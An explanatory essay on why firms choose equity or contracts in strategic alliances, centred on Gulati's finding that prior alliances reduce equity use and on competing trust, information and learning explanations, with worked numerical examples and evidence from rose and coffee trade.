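# Prior Alliances, Trust and the Use of Equity Between Firms

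## How equity and contracts protect alliance partners

A strategic alliance is an agreement by which independent firms pool resources for a shared purpose, such as developing a technology or entering a market that none of them knows well enough alone. The partners remain separately owned and may still compete with each other. Alliances multiplied after the 1970s, as global competition and faster technical change pushed firms to look outside for resources they would once have built themselves. Research on alliances also grew. In their review *The devil you know?*, Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2015) count 16 journal articles on the subject in 1980 and 420 in 2014.

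Much of the research on alliances is about how firms protect themselves when they give a partner access to, say, a laboratory. They can rely on a contract alone (a contractual alliance) or add ownership (an equity alliance), either by founding a company together, known as a joint venture, or by taking a stake in one another. Ownership generally protects better but costs more, so economists expected firms to use it where they had most to lose. In 1995 Ranjay Gulati found that firms also set up joint ventures less often when they had a prior tie, meaning an earlier alliance with each other. Researchers still disagree about whether he was right and, if so, why.

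In an invented example, two firms, A and B, plan joint research on a new battery. A contributes a coating process that no rival has matched, and B contributes its skill in designing cells. B's engineers will have to watch the process at work to design cells that suit it. The process is worth $100 million to A as long as it stays secret, so A puts that value at risk on the day the research begins.

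### What can go wrong

The obvious danger is that B's engineers learn the process and, two years later, B uses it in a battery that it sells on its own. Patents help only in part, as *Transaction Cost Theory*, a 2020 review by Hennart, Silverman, Ilya Cuypers and Gokhan Ertug, points out. They cover only knowledge that someone can write down, the holder has to pay to enforce them, and enforcement varies from country to country. Nor can A simply keep the process secret until B has paid. As the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962, a buyer cannot judge what knowledge is worth until the seller reveals it, and after that the buyer has no need to pay.

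B could also shirk by sending its weaker engineers, saving its best ideas for its own projects and leaving A to do most of the work. Shirking is hard to detect in R&D, according to Sampson (2004), in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*. The partners contribute mostly knowledge, which is difficult to assess from outside, and a disappointing result is weak evidence of shirking because honest research often fails too.

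*Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, an article by the management scholar Bruce Kogut in the magazine Chief Executive, describes how partners usually quarrel over money. Each is tempted to take income from the joint venture indirectly, for example by charging it royalties or setting favourable prices on what it buys from them. The venture then looks healthy in one partner's accounts and poor in the other's.

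Economists call deliberate misconduct opportunism, which means taking advantage of a partner through deceit, misuse of its knowledge or broken promises. Oliver Williamson, who did most to develop transaction cost economics (the study of what it costs to make, police and adapt agreements), defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile". Critics took this as an insult to human nature. Hennart and Silverman answer that the theory requires only that a few firms cheat some of the time and that nobody can tell in advance which ones, and this is enough to make A careful.

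Much of the trouble between partners involves no dishonesty. Verbeke and Greidanus, whose work the same review discusses, argue that most broken commitments come from firms that promised in good faith and then changed their priorities or took on too much. People's views of what is fair also depend on their own position. Loewenstein and colleagues gave all the participants in an experiment the same testimony from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver's insurer, and told half of them that they were the plaintiff and half that they were the defendant. The "plaintiffs" named fair settlements nearly twice as high as the "defendants" did. A and B could disagree over royalties in the same way, with neither of them lying. A safeguard, meaning any arrangement that makes it harder or costlier for a partner to take advantage, may deter a dishonest partner but do little for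 two honest firms that need a way to settle a disagreement.

### From licence to joint venture

A contract can't deal with all of this because A's lawyers can't foresee every turn the research might take. The more ambitious the project, the less they can foresee. Sampson contrasts an alliance to write customised software for industrial clients, where the partners can list inputs and outputs fairly well, with one to develop the next generation of integrated circuits, where they can't. Firms can choose from a range of alliance forms to handle what the contract leaves open.

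The lightest arrangement is a licence. A would let B use the process for a fee, and the two would otherwise operate separately. Knowledge moves in one direction and the firms pool nothing, so a plain licence barely counts as an alliance.

In a joint research contract, the firms combine staff and technology without forming a new company. Sampson quotes several such agreements. Ramtron, a developer of memory chips, agreed with its partner ULVAC that each would keep the intellectual property it had brought and that they would own equal shares of whatever either invented during the alliance. Ramtron and Fujitsu agreed that each firm would manage the work at its own site. These contracts can also specify staffing in detail. SGS-Thomson and Benchmarq each promised at least five employees to a joint team, with one named coordinator on each side to handle all communication.

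With a minority stake, one partner buys shares in the other, or each buys into the other, without forming a new company. The shareholder usually gets some say through a board seat. Pateli and Lioukas (2011) observe in *The Choice of Governance Mode in ICT Alliances* that large firms in turbulent industries often use such stakes to gain access to a small firm's technology. A stake can also carry rights well beyond voting. Robinson and Stuart examined 126 contracts that funded early genomics research at small biotechnology companies. Where the small company was not yet listed on a stock exchange, many of the deals resembled venture capital, with convertible preferred shares and sometimes warrants (rights to buy more shares later), protection against dilution and board seats.

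The equity joint venture is at the far end. It is a separate company that the partners own together, with its own management and board. A and B would each put in cash and people, and A might transfer the coating process itself.

### What ownership adds

Partners who own a venture together share its profits. If B's return comes as dividends from the venture, B earns more when the joint battery does well and less when B shirks. Partners can share the proceeds of a research contract too, so ownership mainly strengthens an incentive that a contract can create.

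The board is a clearer difference between equity and contracts. When SICPA Industries and Flex Products set up a venture, its governing committee had equal numbers from each firm and had to vote unanimously on the tasks the two firms would undertake. Under such a rule, neither partner could steer the research toward its own product line without the other's consent.

Below the board, a joint venture has its own managers, and Sampson regards their independence from the parent firms as the only feature unique to this form. The partners can supervise the use of their resources day by day instead of discovering a breach afterwards. Staff can also transfer to the venture. Sumitomo Metal Industries agreed with Read-Rite, a maker of disk-drive parts, that the people Sumitomo sent to their venture would become the venture's employees, and that Sumitomo would not recall any of them without the consent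 of both the employee and the venture's president. For A this may be the most useful clause, because engineers who had watched the coating process could not return to B's laboratory just because B asked for them.

Finally, each partner has capital in the venture that it could lose. In his Chief Executive article, Kogut compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds the other hostage, because a partner that breaks the agreement puts its own investment at risk. But the investment deters cheating only if it is worth more than what the partner would gain by cheating, and few firms would invest enough to match 100 million dollars of another firm's know-how. So the partners also need the board and the managers to protect them.

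Even then, A is not fully protected. Pateli and Lioukas describe joint ventures as the best form for passing on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working side by side and cannot easily write down. This is a reason to found one, but it also puts A's process at risk, because B's engineers learn the process while A watches them work. Kogut advises A to assume that this will happen and to put a price on it. If the process really is worth 100 million dollars, A should count that amount as part of its capital contribution and take a matching share of the venture. If no price would be enough, A should keep the process out of the venture.

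Alliances with shared ownership still rely on contracts. Ariño and Reuer, in *Alliance Contractual Design* (2004), checked 91 alliances for eight kinds of contract term. The terms were about as common with equity as without it, except for the right to audit the partner, which appeared in 82 percent of the equity contracts and 26 percent of the others. A smaller study of German telecommunications alliances also found audit rights more often in equity contracts, at 44 percent against 11. Contracts without equity can also be strict. Lerner and Merges, whom Ariño and Reuer cite, found 25 types of control right in 200 biotechnology contracts without equity, with an average of more than nine per contract. The ladder from licence to joint venture is therefore a rough guide to control, and a tightly written research contract may give A more control than a loosely run joint venture.

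### What ownership costs

A joint venture is expensive to set up. Besides the terms any alliance needs, the partners have to settle matters that, according to Ariño and Reuer, arise only with equity: where to incorporate, who appoints the directors, how many managers come from each side and who pays them, when the company may issue new shares, and how to break a deadlock if each partner owns half.

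The joint board that protects A also slows the venture down once it is running. Sampson expects research to suffer in particular, because slow decisions and controls on staff weaken the incentive to try something new, and because the owners can end up playing politics over which projects to choose.

A joint venture is also harder to end than a research contract. In both cases the partners must sort out who keeps the patents, but in a joint venture they must also value the shares, decide who may buy them and find a place for the staff. *Independent Perspectives Prove Effective in Resolving JV Disputes*, by the consultancy Ankura, describes an industrial company that weighed a contractual alliance against a joint venture. A contractual alliance would let it keep its intellectual property and would be quicker to end if sales lagged, which mattered because the partner was also a competitor. A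 joint venture would make the partner feel more responsible for sales, but the partner was richer and might eventually buy the whole venture. Some firms agree on exit terms at the start. In a venture between Asea Brown Boveri and Westinghouse, one firm had an option to buy and the other an option to sell.

### More hazard, more ownership

The standard prediction of transaction cost economics comes from weighing these costs against the dangers. Under a contract alone, the expected loss from leaks and shirking grows with the hazard of the alliance. Sampson assumes that the extra cost of a joint venture stays roughly the same whatever the hazard. A contract is therefore cheaper at low hazard, the two are equal at a level she labels h*, and above that level the partners do better with a joint venture. If B made something other than batteries and A held strong patents on its process, a contract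 should be enough. If B sold rival batteries, the process was a trade secret and nobody could predict where the research would lead, A should want ownership.

Williamson focused mainly on specialised investments, such as a plant that is of little use to anyone but one customer, because the customer can then press the owner for better terms. Later scholars considered other risks too. In *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances*, Oxley (1997) treated this "holdup" as one example of a larger class of contractual hazards, and studied the risk of losing control of knowledge in technology alliances. Her data strongly supported the prediction that firms choose forms closer to full ownership when this risk is greater. In a later study she found that American firms did so when their research partners came from countries with weaker patent protection.

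Firms that follow the prediction also seem to do better, though the evidence is less direct. Sampson studied 464 research alliances that telecommunications equipment makers formed between 1991 and 1993, using patents to measure the partners' later innovation. On average, partners benefited 138 percent more from alliances whose form fitted the hazard than from alliances whose form did not. Too much ownership did more harm than too little, and she concludes that a contract is the more efficient choice in all but the most extreme cases. These numbers are tentative because she could not observe hazard directly. She inferred it from the features that made firms more likely to choose a joint venture, which works only if firms choose joint ventures because of hazard.

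If she is right that excess protection is the costlier mistake, it matters a great deal whether A has judged the danger from B correctly. In the standard account, A judges it only from what the partners share, how uncertain the work is, and how well the law protects them. A and B would get the same advice as strangers or on their fifth project together, an assumption that critics attack in the later debate. Repetition does have a small place in Williamson's theory, but its predicted effect is the opposite of Gulati's finding. A firm that often makes the same kind of transaction can spread the overhead of ownership over more transactions, so frequent dealing should favour more ownership. Hennart and Silverman find few tests of this idea, with mixed results, and they suspect that repeated dealing brings several other changes that the tests have not separated from cost.

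### Kinds of trust

Most people would say that prior alliances build trust, but the word covers two expectations, and a firm can hold one without the other. Goodwill trust is the expectation that a partner will not exploit one's weaknesses, even when it could gain by doing so. Competence trust is the expectation that the partner can do its part. A might think B's engineers are superb but expect them to copy the coating process, or be sure of their honesty but doubt that they can build the cell.

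Calculated reliance means relying on a partner because its record and incentives make cheating unlikely. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal list something close to it as a type of trust, based on each side holding the other's investments hostage. But a firm that relies on its partner for this reason need not think well of the partner's character, and it should stop relying on the partner as soon as the incentives change. Real goodwill trust, by contrast, should survive at least some temptation to cheat. The two look much the same from outside because in both cases the firm signs a contract and asks for no shares.

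Researchers have offered three explanations of what a prior alliance changes. On the trust view, working together builds goodwill trust, so a firm has less to fear from its partner and less need for a joint venture. On the information view, a firm can judge its partner by its record in the earlier alliance, and the partner has future business to lose, so the firm can rely on it by calculation, without goodwill trust. On the learning view, the firms have learned how to work together, which lets them write fuller contracts and gives them a reason to use the same form of alliance again.

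## The trust view: repeated partners need less equity

The trust view grew out of a dispute between sociologists and economists over why firms pass up most of their many chances to cheat each other. The sociologist Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, found two explanations in the economics of his day and thought neither was enough.

Many economists, including Williamson, argued that firms prevent cheating through arrangements such as detailed contracts, pay that employees collect only after years of good conduct, and managers with the authority to settle disputes. Granovetter replied that these "do not produce trust but instead are a functional substitute for it". He argued that if people behaved well only because of such arrangements, they would look for ways around them, and everyday business would fill with increasingly ingenious deceit.

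Other economists appealed to a general morality that people absorb from their society. He agreed that some must exist, since otherwise nobody would hand a petrol station attendant a 20-dollar bill for five dollars' worth of petrol. But he thought it could be the main reason for honesty only when strangers meet once and nobody else will hear about it, as when a traveller tips in a roadside restaurant far from home. Even then, he wondered whether people would stay honest if they stood to lose a lot by it.

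Granovetter's own answer was that people prefer to deal with people they know. They trust the word of a friend who has dealt with someone more than that person's general reputation for honesty, and they trust their own past dealings most. He gave four reasons. First, one's own experience costs nothing extra to get. Second, it is detailed and known to be accurate. Third, a partner who expects more business has a financial motive to behave. Fourth, dealings that go on for years gain a social side, which carries "strong expectations of trust and abstention from opportunism". Economists would call the financial motive the value of future business, while the social side is much closer to goodwill trust. Granovetter listed the two together, and researchers have been trying to separate them since.

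Granovetter illustrated the social side with two fires. In a burning theatre, everyone would be safer if they all walked to the door, but each person sensibly runs because nobody can count on the others to walk. Families in burning houses do not trample each other, because each member trusts the others. Business partners are less sure of each other than families are, but he thought that close relations often helped them avoid the same problem.

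Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study of disputes between firms gives the trust view some support. It found that firms rarely sued each other and often settled matters without looking at the contract. Some businessmen disliked careful contracts because they thought planning for every failure suggested distrust and led the partner to do only what the document required. One purchasing agent told Macaulay that you don't read clauses at the other man "if you ever want to do business again". This is weaker evidence of trust, since the agent was polite partly because he wanted more business.

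Robert Eccles's study of house builders in Massachusetts is a better parallel to alliances. The builders went back to the same subcontractors instead of hiring tradesmen as employees. They very rarely used more than two or three in a given trade, however many projects they had that year, even though many others were available. On Williamson's reasoning, one might have expected them to hire, because a subcontractor on a fixed price has an obvious reason to skimp. Granovetter attributed the builders' choice to long relations and the standards of the local building community. He also accepted Eccles's point that builders and subcontractors had invested in learning to work together, which is the core of the learning view.

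Granovetter also doubted that ownership protects as well as economists supposed. In a chemical plant that Melville Dalton studied, head office sent people to make surprise counts of spare parts. Managers usually got a warning, and they hid parts in pits or in departments that the counters had already visited. If managers can hide parts from their own head office, A should not expect a shared board to reveal everything that B's engineers do.

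He therefore predicted that firms would feel pressure to merge their activities where no network of personal relations connected them, or where those relations had gone sour. They should feel no such pressure where stable relations had produced standards of behaviour. He wrote of pressure because firms do not always end up with the most efficient form. Some lack the money to buy a supplier, and some chief executives buy companies to make themselves important.

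Granovetter also warned that trust creates opportunities for fraud. An embezzler can steal because his employer trusts him with the accounts, and the more the employer trusts him, the more he can steal. Diamond dealers seal valuable deals with a handshake in a close community where news of cheating spreads quickly, yet the trade has had a series of well-publicised insider thefts. So a firm that wrongly trusts its partner enough to do without a joint venture will lose more than a suspicious firm would have.

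### How an earlier alliance could replace a joint venture

Granovetter was writing about whether one firm should absorb another's work. Ten years later Gulati (1995), in *Does Familiarity Breed Trust*, applied the idea to the choice between equity and contract in alliances. He objected that researchers treated each alliance as independent. He thought this was a reasonable shortcut in studies of whether a firm should make a part or buy it, because the same two firms seldom face that choice repeatedly, but allied firms may form several alliances with each other over the years.

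Suppose that A and B spent three years testing battery safety together before they planned the coating project. The test project was small and contained little worth stealing. Their engineers met every week, and some became friends.

In those years A learned things about B that it could hardly have learned from outside, such as whether B sent good people, whether it reported bad results promptly, and how it handled information that belonged to others. Gulati and Gargiulo (1999), in *Where Do Interorganizational Networks Come From?*, point out that much of what a firm wants to know about a partner is confidential, and the partner may not reveal it outside an established relationship. One of the 153 managers they interviewed at 11 large multinationals said that his partners were "familiar with many of our projects from their very inception", and that his own firm heard about the partners' product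 goals just as early.

A and B also settled small quarrels. When a test failed, they split the bill, and when B was late, A waited and B later returned the courtesy. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal describe how norms of reciprocity and equity, in the sense of fairness, can develop over repeated dealings. Partners may also spend money and managers' time on understanding each other's goals. None of this appears in a contract, but each firm now has an idea of what the other will think is fair.

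A therefore expects less opportunism from B than from a stranger. This contradicts the transaction cost assumption that firms cannot tell in advance which partners will cheat. Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012), in *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, identify this as a disagreement between the disciplines. Sociologists tend to think that opportunism varies across firms and situations, and that experience with a partner helps to predict it.

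Suppose A has a process worth 100 million dollars and puts the chance that a stranger would leak it under a contract at 10 percent, an expected loss of 10 million. A joint venture would cut the chance to 2 percent but cost an extra 5 million to set up and run, for a total of 7 million, so A should choose the joint venture. After three good years with B, A puts the chance of a leak under a contract at 3 percent. The expected loss is now 3 million, less than the 5 million a joint venture would cost even if it prevented every leak, so A should sign a contract.

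The calculation is the same whether the probability fell because A has come to believe in the good character of B's people or because A thinks B now has too much to lose.

### What Gulati found

Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal report the design of the 1995 study. Gulati used 2,400 alliances that American, European and Japanese firms formed between 1970 and 1989 in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and automobiles. He explained the choice of form with a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that can go only one of two ways. If p is the probability that an alliance uses equity, the model has roughly this form:

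log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (joint research) + c × (prior ties) + other features

The method finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the alliances in the data. A positive b means that joint research makes equity more likely when the other listed features are the same, and a negative c means that prior ties make it less likely. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If every prior tie cut the odds by a third, for example, a pair of strangers with a 50 percent chance of using equity would have a 40 percent chance after one earlier alliance and about 31 percent after two. (These figures are invented too.)

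Gulati found that alliances with shared research and development were more likely to use equity, as the economists had predicted. Repeated alliances between the same two partners were less likely to use it, and he called the evidence for this strong. For A and B, the plan to do research together makes a joint venture more likely, and the three years of safety testing make one less likely.

The two results support each other. Firms seemed to respond to the danger of sharing research when they chose the form of an alliance, so it is reasonable to read the lower use of equity among repeated partners as a sign that they saw less danger in a partner they knew. If joint research had made no difference, the firms might not have been considering hazards at all, and the lower use of equity would be weak evidence of trust. Gulati kept the economists' account of hazards and objected only to using it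 alone.

The weak point is that Gulati did not measure trust but inferred it from the number of earlier alliances. According to Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal, early research on trust in alliances generally used past cooperation as a stand-in. A count can't show whether anyone at one firm thinks well of anyone at the other. Gulati and Maxim Sytch later studied trust between two American carmakers and their suppliers, and found that its link with history was uneven, with a period of ambivalence early in the relationship (Gulati and Sytch, 2008, *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*).

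Repeated partners also differ from strangers in ways unrelated to growing trust. Firms choose whether to work with a partner again, and those that fell out usually don't. Gulati and Gargiulo found that earlier alliances between two firms made a new one between them more likely. So the pairs with a long history in the data are mostly those that got on. B may have been honest from the start, and the first alliance may only have let A find this out, rather than making B more trustworthy.

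Repeated partners might also use less new equity because they still hold equity from an earlier alliance. Two firms that already own a joint venture might run a new project through it, or use a simple contract for the new project because they can already raise disputes on the venture's board. Some later studies of other alliances have not found Gulati's pattern, which is one reason to take such explanations seriously.

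### Does fear of losing the partner count as trust?

People who cite Gulati's 1995 paper often treat it as a claim about goodwill. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal, for example, cite it alongside Granovetter for trust that comes from social relationships, which they distinguish from trust based on incentives. If Gulati meant only goodwill, evidence that firms behave well out of self-interest would count against his claim.

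His later writing draws this distinction differently. In their 2012 review, Gulati and colleagues divide research on why partners cooperate into several traditions, and they list his 1995 work under one that they call social-structural. In this tradition, existing ties show a firm which partners are trustworthy, and they deter cheating because a cheat's reputation suffers among the firms it deals with. The review has a separate heading for research based on trust in the psychological sense, where partners may refrain from cheating even when they have both the motive and the opportunity, because it would violate their principles and damage their self-image.

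Gulati and Gargiulo make a similar distinction between trust and deterrence in alliance networks. Direct experience of a partner helps a firm learn about the partner's competence and reliability, and "amplifies trust". Third parties provide deterrence. If A and B both work with C, each knows that the other can tell C about its bad behaviour.

Gulati counts deterrence among the things that past alliances provide, although he connects it more with reputation among other firms than with the loss of one partner's business. The 2012 review puts the prospect of future dealings under economics, as a private sanction. Including deterrence makes Gulati's position harder to refute but less distinctive. A critic who shows that repeated partners behave well because they fear for their reputations has not contradicted him. But the 1995 result is not evidence that firms give up ownership out of goodwill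 trust in particular, because deterrence would also explain it.

### Equity as a way to coordinate

Three years later, Gulati and Singh (1998) gave a further reason for firms to use equity, unrelated to cheating. *The architecture of cooperation* studied the costs of coordination, which arise when each firm's tasks depend on the other's.

In the battery project, the thickness of A's coating depends on the shape of B's cell, and the best shape depends on the coating. Even if both firms were honest, someone would have to decide which version to build this month. The managers of a joint venture can do that, while the partners in a contractual alliance have to reach agreement each time. Gulati and his co-authors later made the more general point that even partners whose interests match completely have to divide the work and fit the pieces together.

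Gulati and Singh also looked at more than two forms of alliance. They used a multinomial logit, which extends the logistic model to several outcomes and so can separate, for example, minority stakes from joint ventures instead of grouping both as "equity". According to Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal, prior ties again went with less use of joint ventures. This shows that the 1995 result did not depend on a simple split between equity and no equity, but it is not independent confirmation, because the review describes the same 2,400 alliances from the same years and industries.

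The result is harder to interpret because repeated partners also learn to coordinate. During the safety tests, A and B learned how to exchange data, whom to call and how long the other side takes to answer. They may now be able to manage without a joint venture's managers, which would reduce their use of equity even if A trusted B no more than before. A firm can also trust its partner completely and still want a joint venture because their tasks are so closely linked. Trust should therefore replace ownership most where the partners mainly worry about theft and their tasks are easy to separate.

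### What only the trust view predicts

All three views can explain why repeated partners might use less equity. Their predictions differ on what happens when circumstances change, or on what else the partners do.

Suppose B announces that it will leave the battery business once the coating project is over. It will then have no future business with A to protect, and it may care little about its reputation among battery makers. If A trusted B only because it calculated that B had too much to lose by cheating, A should now ask for a joint venture or drop the project. If A's trust rests on goodwill, it should still be willing to sign a contract, unless the temptation to cheat is enormous. The trust view therefore predicts that some repeated partners will still use contracts in an alliance that both know is their last.

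The trust view also gives more weight to particular people. Granovetter wrote about personal relations, and he thought their strength lay in the relation itself rather than in either party alone. If the engineers and managers who ran the safety tests have all left by the time the coating project starts, much of the trust should have gone with them, unless fair dealing has become a habit at both firms. On the information and learning views, the change of staff should matter much less, because A would still have B's record and the old contract in its files.

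For the same reason, a record with other firms should be a poor substitute for a shared past. Suppose firm D has behaved perfectly in ten alliances, none of them with A. On the trust view, A should still ask D for more protection than it asks of B, because A and D have no relationship yet, whereas a calculating A might treat D as well as it treats B. The difference is one of degree, because Granovetter also valued the word of a trusted informant.

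The trust and learning views disagree most clearly about the contract. On the learning view, a pair that began with a joint venture should tend to set up another, with a fuller contract. If the partners have come to trust each other, they should move over time toward forms with less equity, and may write less down. Macaulay's businessmen would even have called a detailed contract from an old partner an insult.

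## The information view: a good record and future business are enough

On the information view, A can judge a contract safe enough without a joint venture because it has seen how B behaves and B wants more of its business. This holds even if years of shared work have not changed how the two firms treat each other. Such a calculation could produce Gulati's result even among firms with no goodwill toward each other.

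### Williamson's objection to the word "trust"

Williamson (1993) answered the sociologists in *Opportunism and its Critics*. He granted that most people in business give little or no thought to cheating most of the time, partly because their upbringing has made them decent. To explain why firms still need safeguards, he quoted the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought societies need sanctions mainly to assure people who obey willingly that they will not lose out to those who don't.

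Williamson objected to how scholars used the word "trust". Diego Gambetta, who edited an influential 1988 book on the subject, defined trusting someone as thinking it likely enough that they will help us, or at least not harm us, for us to consider cooperating with them. If trust means only that, then "A trusts B" reports A's estimate of a probability, and A could give the estimate instead. Williamson thought real trust was something else, and called calculated trust "a contradiction in terms".

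*Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) retells his best-known example, a loan made over the telephone. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. He rang Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager of its Norwegian department lent him the money with nothing signed. The sociologist James Coleman had used the loan to illustrate trust, but he had also explained it as a bet that the banker should take if the odds of repayment are greater than the amount he could lose divided by the amount he could gain. If the bank stood to earn, say, £10,000, it needed odds better than 20 to 1, or a little over a 95 percent chance of repayment.

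Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, treated Hambros's loan to the shipowner as a calculated risk rather than an act of trust. He thought Hambros made the loan because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of doing more business with him. The information view of alliances rests on the same two reasons.

Williamson preferred to speak of credible commitments. Suppose a supplier must build a plant that only one customer can use. The supplier will charge more if the customer offers no protection against holdup, and can charge less if the customer agrees to pay a large cancellation fee. The fee explains the lower price, though an observer might say that the firms with the fee trust each other more.

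Williamson also worried that if scholars describe ordinary commerce in the language of trust, cynics will ignore them, while innocent people will believe them and sign bad deals. He reserved real trust for family, friends and lovers, who forgive lapses and do not monitor each other or weigh up each favour separately. Möllering surveyed two decades of debate about this argument and analysed 432 articles that cited Williamson.

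### Learning from a partner's record

A firm can know its alliance partner as the banker knows the shipowner. Suppose that 60 percent of firm A's possible partners never cheat and the other 40 percent cheat in half of their alliances. A cannot tell in advance which kind a partner is. If the partner cheats, A loses $100 million. Equity prevents cheating but costs A $15 million more than a contract.

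A stranger is an opportunist with probability 0.4 and cheats with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Under a contract, A's expected loss is $20 million. Equity costs less than that, so A should insist on it.

Now suppose that A has already been through one alliance with B under a contract, and B did not cheat. To see what this is worth, imagine 100 firms in B's position. All 60 reliable firms come out with a clean record. So do 20 of the 40 opportunists, because they happened not to cheat this time. That makes 80 clean records, of which 20 belong to opportunists, so the chance that B is an opportunist has fallen from 40 percent to 25 percent. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

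P(opportunist | clean record) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.25

The chance that B cheats next time is half of that, and A's expected loss is now $12.5 million. That is less than the cost of equity, so A should sign a contract. A second clean alliance would bring the expected loss down to about $7 million and a third to about $4 million.

Gulati's pattern appears here without any trust beyond an estimate of risk. B is as honest as it was when the two firms met, but the cheats have dropped out and A knows more about the firms that remain.

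The pattern depends on the stakes. If cheating would cost A less than $75 million, a contract is the better choice even with a stranger. If it would cost more than $120 million, A should want equity even if its partner did not cheat in one earlier alliance. The earlier alliance changes A's decision only between those figures. A study that mixes trivial alliances with very risky ones may therefore find a weak effect of prior ties even if every firm in it reasons as A does.

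In the example, A learns about B only if B had a chance to cheat. If the first alliance had been a joint venture that made cheating impossible, an opportunist would have behaved just like a reliable firm, and the chance that B was an opportunist would still be 40 percent. So A has to learn from an alliance governed by contract alone, such as the three years of battery safety tests, where there was little worth stealing. An opportunist might behave well in a small project and wait for a large one, but the example assumes that opportunists cheat half the time whatever the stakes.

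### What cheating would cost B

A learns from B's record what kind of firm B is. The prospect of future business can protect A even if B is entirely selfish and A knows it.

A relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value the relationship. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain that firms rely on these agreements so much because they can cover things that only the partners can see, such as whether B sent its best engineers, while a formal contract has to use terms that a court can check. But no court will enforce a relational contract, so each partner must stand to lose more by ending the relationship than it would gain by breaking its word.

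Suppose that B could gain G once by cheating A. While the relationship lasts, B earns V a year more than it would earn without A. If B cheats, A finds out and never works with B again, so B loses V in every later year. A dollar due next year is worth only d dollars today, where d is less than one. This is partly because money today can earn interest, and partly because the relationship may end for some other reason. B's total loss is then

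dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV / (1 − d)

and B will keep its word if G ≤ dV / (1 − d). Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, a review of the evidence, derive the same condition from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any one round but both do better if neither cheats. In that game G is the extra payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, and V is the difference between a year of cooperation and a year in which both cheat.

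Let G be $30 million and V be $8 million. If d is 0.8, B would lose 0.8 × 8 / 0.2, or $32 million, by cheating. That is more than it would gain, so A can rely on a contract. If d is 0.75, B would lose only $24 million, and it will cheat. Leaving interest aside, this small drop in d means that the chance each year that the relationship will end anyway rises from one in five to one in four.

Equity can close the gap. If B also has $6 million of shares in a joint venture, which it would forfeit by cheating, its total loss rises from $24 million to $30 million and cheating no longer pays. Future business and equity are substitutes here, since each million of one replaces a million of the other. Hostages are therefore more practical than they seemed in the case of strangers, who expect no future business and so must put up the full $30 million they could gain by cheating.

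Past dealings don't enter the calculation, so it explains Gulati's result only if a prior tie is a sign of more business to come. That is plausible, since Gulati and Gargiulo found that firms that had allied before were more likely to ally again. If strangers put d at 0.75 and old partners put it at 0.8, the strangers need $6 million of equity and the old partners need none.

Ongoing alliances are a more direct sign of what a partner has to lose. Ryall and Sampson (2006), in *Do Prior Alliances Influence Alliance Contract Structure?*, examined 52 technology alliance contracts in telecommunications equipment and microelectronics. Partners that had another ongoing alliance with each other wrote less detailed contracts. Ryall and Sampson suggest that the other alliance acts as a mutual hostage, because a firm that cheats in one puts both at risk. Partners with earlier alliances wrote more detailed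 contracts, which fits the learning view better. The evidence is thin, since only 14 of the contracts were between firms that had worked together before, and it concerns the detail of contracts rather than the use of equity.

Future business protects A only if A can tell when B has cheated. If A would notice with probability q, B's expected loss falls to q × dV / (1 − d). At d = 0.8, this exceeds the $30 million gain only if q is at least 94 percent. Few firms could be that sure of catching a partner that kept its best ideas for itself. If A judges B by results instead, it will sometimes blame an honest partner for bad luck. Doornik (2006), in *Relational Contracting in Partnerships*, studied partnerships, such as joint ventures, whose performance outsiders cannot verify. Her analysis implies that the best self-enforcing contract may require the partners to part after bad outcomes. This is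 a wasteful way to keep research partners honest, because research projects often fail even when nobody cheats.

Even when the condition holds, the partners may not cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating too, however valuable future business would be. According to Macchiavello and Morjaria, people in laboratory games cooperate more when the condition holds, but far less than the theory predicts. They conclude that cooperation needs a shared idea of what each side is supposed to do, and some trust that the other understands it too.

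### Evidence from roses, coffee and airlines

Economists have tested these ideas mostly on trade, where they can use prices to estimate what a firm would gain by cheating. Macchiavello and Morjaria studied Kenyan rose growers, who can sell through an auction in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers. The auction inspects the flowers and guarantees payment. Selling directly avoids the auction's fees, but either side can cheat. A buyer can claim that the roses arrived wilted and refuse to pay, and a grower can sell the roses at auction instead of delivering them if the price there jumps.

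Prices are about 40 percent higher around Valentine's Day than in an average week, so partners gain most from cheating then. The volume they still trade directly that week gives a minimum estimate of the value of their relationship. The estimated value averaged nearly four weeks' turnover. It was higher in older relationships, partly because the less valuable ones had ended, but it also grew within relationships that lasted.

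Violence after Kenya's election of December 2007 left many growers unable to harvest enough roses to fill all their orders. They were most reliable towards buyers they had dealt with for a middling length of time, and less so towards the newest and the oldest. Macchiavello and Morjaria think the new relationships were not yet worth protecting, while in the old ones the growers had already proved themselves reliable. That fits the idea that buyers learn from a record. If growers had chosen out of loyalty, they would probably have put their oldest buyers first. But they may have let down their oldest buyers because they expected to be forgiven, and that would look a lot like trust.

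The coffee trade is a closer parallel to the choice between equity and contract. Blouin and Macchiavello, also covered in the same review, examined 800 advance sales by more than 300 exporters in 21 developing countries. Some contracts fixed the price at signing. Others tied it to the world price on delivery, which gave exporters no reason to sell elsewhere if the market rose, but no protection if it fell. When the world price rose unexpectedly, defaults increased on fixed-price contracts but not on the others. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that about half of all defaults were deliberate.

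Partners with longer relationships were more likely to use fixed prices, giving up a safeguard that newer partners kept, much as Gulati's repeated partners gave up equity. However, some exporters in relationships valuable enough to support a fixed price still defaulted when the market moved far enough, as the inequality implies when G grows too large.

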